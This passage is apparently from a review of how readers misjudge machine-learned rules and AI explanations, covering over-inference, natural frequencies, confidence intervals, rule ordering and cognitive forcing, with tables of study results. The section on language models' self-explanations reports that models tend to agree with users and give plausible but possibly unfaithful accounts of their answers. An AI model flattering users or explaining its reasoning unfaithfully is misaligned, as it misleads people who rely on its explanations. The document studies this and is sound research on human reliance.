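Readers can't tell from a rule's confidence whether the rule is circular. Suppose the mushroom records include a column for whether each mushroom is safe to eat. A program could learn the rule "IF not safe to eat THEN poisonous", with a confidence close to 100% because the condition almost repeats the conclusion. The high confidence might make the rule look like a discovery, much as "charged leptons" made the candy explanation look like science.

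This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. Unlike an invented word, a real percentage contains information. A low percentage can also count against a rule, and most people know roughly what 90% means. However, Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lai and Tan in which stating a model's accuracy increased trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. That figure described a whole model, not a rule, but the result suggests that even an unimpressive number can make a system more convincing.

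If percentages work like jargon, they should add more plausibility to rules with an obvious gap than to rules that already seem complete. For example, a figure might do more for the rule that linked corruption to international calling codes, which participants in the Explain-a-LOD study disliked, than for the rule about Olympic host cities, which they liked. An experiment could show people both kinds of rule with no figure, with the rule's confidence, or with a meaningless number such as "rule index: 87". If the meaningless number also made the rules with gaps more plausible, people would be responding to the presence of a number rather than to its meaning.

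### Inferring more than an explanation contains

A correct and faithful explanation can still mislead people who read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for every explanation to be completely faithful.

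For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one. For example, a chart of feature importance shows how much each measurement affects the model's prediction, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct response to a statement that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk was therefore "cannot infer".

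In the table, the figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation contained the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual (a change that would reverse the prediction) | 53% | 39% |
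| The model itself, as a decision tree or an equation | 50% | about 27% |

Random guessing among the three responses would have been right 33% of the time. When the correct response was "cannot infer", people did worse than this for three of the four explanations, so many of them must have thought the explanation supported a conclusion that it did not.

Xuan and colleagues offer mixed evidence for their conclusion that people are more likely to misinterpret the explanations they understand best. People misread both charts more often than the counterfactuals, which they found harder to understand. But they did not misread either chart significantly more often than the model itself, which was as hard to understand as the counterfactuals. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, some of which may have been trickier than others.

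People who drew an unsupported conclusion often felt surer of their answer than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. Some of this difference may come from the response options, because people who feel unsure are more likely to choose "cannot infer".

The study did not test single if-then rules, but they leave similar questions unanswered. A reader who learns that a model classifies foul-smelling mushrooms as poisonous might infer that odor is the model's most important feature, or that the model would classify the same mushroom as edible if it had no smell. Neither follows from the rule, since the model may respond mainly to another feature that foul-smelling mushrooms share. Showing the rule's 95% confidence would not correct either mistake.

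### Language models' explanations of themselves

Large language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these self-explanations are highly plausible, but that it is questionable whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to a record of how it got there. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with their users, so an explanation may seem right partly because it fits what the user already believes.

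Two 2026 studies cited in Herrewijnen and colleagues' position paper (Palta et al. and Fan et al.) show that people often find a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong. Such explanations may also make the error harder to notice. How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. In the position paper's example, a medical explanation full of technical terms might convince a patient, while a doctor would see the flaws in its reasoning.

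Two other papers found similar effects, but their judges were AI models, not people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations of energy forecasts made the judges report more certainty without making them more accurate. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models were on average about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer about an image when the answer came with a plausible explanation.

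It is difficult to test whether a self-explanation is faithful. A common method is to delete the words that the explanation lists as important and check whether the model's answer changes. But a language model's answer might change only because the deletion made the text look odd, or stay the same because the model was relying on what it had learned in training rather than on the text. The same question can also produce different answers and explanations on different runs.

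Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as reports of how a model works. This makes sense when people can check the arguments. A doctor can compare the evidence a model gives for a diagnosis with the patient's records, and that evidence may be useful even if the model didn't rely on it. But this approach would not have helped the law students, who had to decide whether to trust a model that used race and gender. They needed a faithful explanation, and couldn't tell from the rules they saw whether they had one.

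## Interface choices that strengthen or weaken the biases

Changing how a rule is displayed may help people weigh the evidence for it, but can't make the rule faithful to its model. Kliegr and colleagues suggest a remedy for each of the twenty effects they discuss, such as showing counts, removing redundant rules or asking users to justify their choices. They took most of these remedies from psychology, where the evidence for them is mixed, and found no study that had tried them on machine-learned rules.

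There is still little research on how to present rules. Ma (2024) notes in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, that user studies have examined rules less than examples and feature weights. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) write in *Explanation User Interfaces* that designers often treat the presentation of explanations as secondary.

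### Percentages and counts

The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) describe an imaginary doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 healthy people. The doctor needs only these two counts to estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, which is 8/(8 + 95), or 7.8%. Someone who knows only the percentages has to calculate (0.01 × 0.80)/(0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) to get the same answer.

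Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. They counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the student's written working followed Bayes' theorem.

| Information given | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is, and how common the symptom is with and without it | 16% | 46% |
| How common the symptom is, and how common symptom and disease are together | 28% | 50% |

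Natural frequencies also reduced confusion of the inverse. With the fuller information, 23% of answers based on probabilities were at or near the inverse probability, compared with 12% of answers based on natural frequencies.

Later research confirmed that natural frequencies help but found that many people still fail. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the averages from the published version of that analysis as 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In its own experiment, many participants converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating, which may be one reason for the failures. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and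 Liu, 2009) studied 342 students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Experts can benefit too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of physicians solved diagnostic problems correctly with frequencies.

These experiments are less relevant to rules than they seem, because displaying a rule's confidence already spares readers the calculation. Natural frequencies might still help readers understand that confidence is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that have the predicted outcome, not the reverse. They also show how many cases the percentage is based on. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage mention that counts carry this extra information, but they asked participants only for a single estimate and did not test whether people use the number of cases.

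Any benefit from stating confidence as a frequency depends on showing the real counts. If the real record is 29 out of 55, "53 out of 100" is a reworded percentage that hides the sample size. In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 15 students solved problems stated either as probabilities or as percentages of a group. They correctly answered about 12% of the probability problems and 11% of the percentage problems, so mentioning a group without giving the counts made little difference.

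Kliegr and colleagues also recommend giving support as a number of cases, because a share of the dataset can make a large sample look small. Support as a share is a joint probability, the chance that a case meets both the rule's conditions and its conclusion. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) point out in *How general is the natural frequency effect?* that most researchers on natural frequencies over the previous 30 years studied only conditional probabilities, such as rule confidence. Most of that research therefore provides little evidence about how to present support.

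Showing counts may not be enough. The display in the film-rule experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues already included them, and workers still had no clear preference for rules with more support. The experiment did not compare counts with shares, and the wording of the display may partly explain the result. But counts also leave the hardest step, working out the margin of error, to the reader. The first film rule covers 18 times as many films as the second, yet its margin of error is only about four times smaller, and few people could work that out from the counts of 995 and 55.

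### A range around rule confidence

A program can show how certain a rule's confidence is by displaying an interval around it. For the two film rules, the 95% intervals are 49% to 55% and 40% to 65%. A reader can see that the ranges overlap and that the second rule's figure is much less certain. An interval also conveys the number of cases in percentages, which could give that number more influence, since Tversky found that people rely more on information in the same units as their answer.

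Kliegr and colleagues recommend intervals and mention one kind of rule learner, Bayesian decision lists, that already supplies them. In the closest test they cite, Kachelmeier and Messier gave auditors a formula for calculating how many items to check, and the auditors chose larger samples than they did by intuition. This shows that a calculation can correct people's intuitions about sample size, but the auditors did not have to interpret an interval.

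Nobody appears to have tested intervals on explanation rules, and readers could misinterpret them. A rule that is right in 9 out of 10 cases would have a range of 60% to 98%, while one that is right in 80 out of 100 would have a range of 71% to 87%. An optimistic reader might notice only that the first range reaches higher. Showing just the lower end ("probably right at least 60% of the time") would prevent this, but it would make every rule based on few cases look bad, including the good ones.

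Replacing the numbers with words is unlikely to help. Kliegr and colleagues cite research by Martire and others on describing the strength of forensic evidence to jurors. Numbers worked best, and people often misunderstood verbal labels for weak evidence. Kliegr and colleagues therefore advise against descriptions such as "strong relationship".

### The order of rules and conditions

What people read first can affect how they interpret the rest, which psychologists call the primacy effect. In an experiment by Bond and others, 48% of participants said they would buy a product when they read its description before its price, compared with 22% when they read the price first.

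Kliegr and colleagues recommend listing the strongest rules first, but add that it is unclear which measure of strength to use. The choice can reverse the list:

| Rule's record | Position by rule confidence | Position by lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 (100%) | 3 (44%) |
| 9 of 10 | 2 (90%) | 2 (60%) |
| 80 of 100 | 3 (80%) | 1 (71%) |

Sorting by confidence puts the rule with the least evidence at the top, so the primacy effect would add to people's neglect of sample size. Sorting by the lower end of the interval would make the two biases counteract each other. Neither method suits an ordered rule list, because moving a rule would change the model's predictions.

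Lau and Coiera tested three versions of a search system for health information. The effect of document order disappeared when the system reshuffled some of the documents to counteract it, but remained when people had to mark each document as evidence for, against or neutral. Kliegr and colleagues nevertheless recommend letting users annotate rules, partly because Mumma and Wilson found that taking notes reduced bias in clinical judgements. In that study, teaching people about the bias was the least effective of three methods.

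The order of conditions within a rule might matter too. "Foul odor AND white veil" and "white veil AND foul odor" are logically the same rule, but a reader who starts with the odor may be convinced before reaching the veil. Kliegr and colleagues suggest putting the most predictive condition first. The experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues could not properly test whether order matters, because workers who were sensitive to order were more likely to fail the entry quiz.

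### Rules that repeat one another

The reiteration effect is people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, even if it is false. Rule learners can easily trigger this effect because their output often contains many overlapping rules. A list might include "IF odor is foul THEN poisonous" and two more versions of that rule, one that adds a white veil as a condition and one that adds close gills. A reader would see the claim about odor three times, although all three rules could be based on the same mushrooms.

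Kliegr and colleagues suggest removing redundant rules, or grouping similar ones so that users first see one rule per group. Some learning programs already try to minimize overlap between rules. If overlapping rules stay, the interface can show how many cases they share. Indirect support for this comes from Hess and Hagen, who found that people believed gossip more when it came from several sources, especially independent ones. Readers may treat overlapping rules as independent sources unless told otherwise.

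Rules that an analyst rejects could also affect later judgments. Kliegr and colleagues cite a suggestion by Schwarz and others that information people first judged negatively can influence them positively after as little as 30 minutes. An analyst who dismisses a weak rule in the morning might therefore be readier to accept a similar one in the afternoon. Kliegr and colleagues also recommend that interfaces let people save rules and review them later, which could have the same effect. A program could reduce the risk by recording why the analyst rejected a rule and showing that reason with any similar rule.

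Weak rules can also make a mediocre rule look good by comparison. In an experiment by Tversky and Simonson, 43% of participants chose a $180 microwave oven over a cheaper brand. When the experimenters added a $200 oven of the same make that was a worse deal, 60% chose the $180 one. Kliegr and colleagues expect a similar effect if a user lowers the minimum confidence and a rule with 70% confidence then appears among weaker rules with the same conclusion.

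### The wording of "and"

In research by Hertwig and others, about a quarter of participants shaded a diagram of the phrase "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as if "and" joined two groups. Kliegr and colleagues suggest wording that rules out this reading, such as "bank tellers who are feminists" or "and also". They also suggest decision trees, where a reader follows one branch after another, but acknowledge little evidence for this.

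Adding the word "simultaneously", as Fürnkranz and colleagues did, probably doesn't make "and" clear enough, since many candidates still failed the quiz on it. Showing the number of cases after each condition might be clearer. A reader who sees "in English: 995 films; also released in 2010: 55 films" can tell that the second condition shrinks the group.

### Evidence for and against each conclusion

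Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to disregard the rest. Analysts with a theory may pick the rules that support it from a long list and ignore the others. An interface can make this harder by showing the evidence for and against every possible conclusion.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested such a display. They measured how strongly each fact *x* supports a conclusion *h* by its weight of evidence:

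weight of evidence = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive value supports the conclusion and a negative one counts against it. The measure also works for a rule. In the invented mushroom table, 90 of the 900 poisonous mushrooms (10%) and 10 of the 900 edible ones (1.1%) have a white veil and a foul odor, so the ratio inside the brackets is 9. Finding both features multiplies the odds that a mushroom is poisonous by 9, however common poisonous mushrooms are. If half of all mushrooms are poisonous, this raises the probability to 90%, and if 5% are, it raises it to 32%. Showing the ratio could therefore help reduce base-rate neglect, because it separates what the rule adds from how common poisonous mushrooms are.

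In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence, but not the price it supported. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence with the recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
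|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Difference | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The third row of figures is the most informative. Hiding the recommendation made people agree with the model less often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Evidence on all three prices also reduced agreement with wrong predictions, but most people still reached the same answer as the model when it was right. The Brier score, which measures how well people's stated probabilities matched the correct answers, improved by a small but statistically significant amount, and participants took no longer.

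The display also increased under-reliance. People who used it disagreed with correct predictions 24.4% of the time, compared with 17.8% in the group that saw recommendations. Whether this matters depends on how often the model is right. If these rates stayed the same with a better model, and people who avoided its mistakes always chose the correct price, people would make more correct decisions with the ordinary recommendation once the model's accuracy exceeded about 76%. Many real models are more accurate than that, so the display may be most useful when the model often fails.

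The evidence itself could mislead people. For one house whose price was high, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up experiment who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

Le and colleagues showed weights for six features of a house, not if-then rules. A similar display for rules could take the rules that match a case and show the strongest one for each conclusion. This would reveal conflicts between rules, such as the one over foul-smelling mushrooms with green spots. Nobody appears to have tested such a display.

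Simple instructions may also reduce confirmation bias. Wolfe and Britt studied the closely related myside bias, in which people neglect arguments against their own position. They told some participants to look for evidence on both sides, and 27.5% of them showed the bias, compared with 50% of the control group. An interface could easily include such an instruction. But Wolfe and Britt also found more myside bias among people who define a good argument as one that facts can prove, and Kliegr and colleagues suspect that many data analysts think this way.

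### Slowing people down

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. For example, they may have to make their own decision before seeing the model's prediction, ask for the prediction, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The designs mainly helped people with a high need for cognition.

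Later tests gave mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The second finding is discouraging for explanation rules, because people can easily check that a mushroom smells foul but need expert knowledge or a lot of data to check that foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous.

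The question people have to answer may matter more than the delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI system had produced for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm.

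Users in that study considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better. Designers who choose a remedy by asking users what they like could therefore choose the wrong one. For a film rule, a question about assumptions might be "Why would this pattern also hold for films that are not in these data?" It is unknown whether this question would have the same effect, because checking a plan for a piece of writing is quite different from judging a statistical claim.

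### A redesigned display for the film rules

The original display gave each film rule a five-sentence paragraph. A redesigned version could put the two rules side by side, with the broader one first:

| What the user sees | First rule | Second rule | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films the rule is about | Films that are in English | Films that are in English and were also released in 2010 | Misreading "and" |
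| Record | Of these 995 films, 518 had bad ratings and 477 did not | Of these 55 films, 29 had bad ratings and 26 did not | Confusion of the inverse; confirmation bias |
| Rule confidence, with likely range | 52% (49% to 55%) | 53% (40% to 65%) | Neglect of sample size |
| Overlap | Includes all 55 films in the second rule | All 55 films are also in the first rule | Reiteration effect |
| English-language films from other years | – | 489 of 940 had bad ratings (52%) | Preference for added detail |

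The display sorts the rules by the lower end of the range, so the primacy effect would favor the rule with more evidence. The last row shows that the year adds almost nothing. A complete display would also give the share of all films in the data with bad ratings, to counter base-rate neglect. If that share were 50%, neither rule would help much in predicting whether a film has bad ratings.

All this information could overwhelm people, and the original paragraphs already seem to have slowed workers down. A simpler solution is to leave out the second rule, since it repeats the first with less evidence and no better accuracy. This would suit someone who wants to learn about films, but not someone who needs to know why a model rejected a particular film, if the model used the second rule.

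Any test of the new display should include pairs in which the more specific rule is better. Otherwise, a display that led people to choose the broader rule every time would look like a success. Researchers would also need to add the changes one at a time to find out which work.

### How well researchers have tested each remedy

In the table, "untested" means that no study appears to have tried the remedy on a machine-learning explanation, even if psychologists have tried it on other tasks.

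| Remedy | Bias | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts beside the percentage | Neglect of sample size | Tested on rules: no clear preference for more support |
| Natural frequencies instead of percentages | Confusion of the inverse, base-rate neglect | Untested; helps with probability problems |
| Support as a number, not a share | Neglect of sample size | Untested |
| Interval around rule confidence | Neglect of sample size | Untested |
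| Strongest rules or conditions first | Primacy effect | Untested; reordering helped in a search system |
| Removing or grouping overlapping rules | Reiteration effect | Untested |
| Clearer wording of "and" | Misreading "and" | Untested; adding quiz questions on "and" had mixed results with rules |
| Evidence for and against each conclusion | Confirmation bias, over-reliance | Tested on other explanations: less over-reliance, some under-reliance |
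| Making people think before accepting an answer | Over-reliance | Tested on other explanations: mixed results, and users may dislike it |
| Instructions to consider both sides | Confirmation bias | Untested; reduced myside bias in one experiment |
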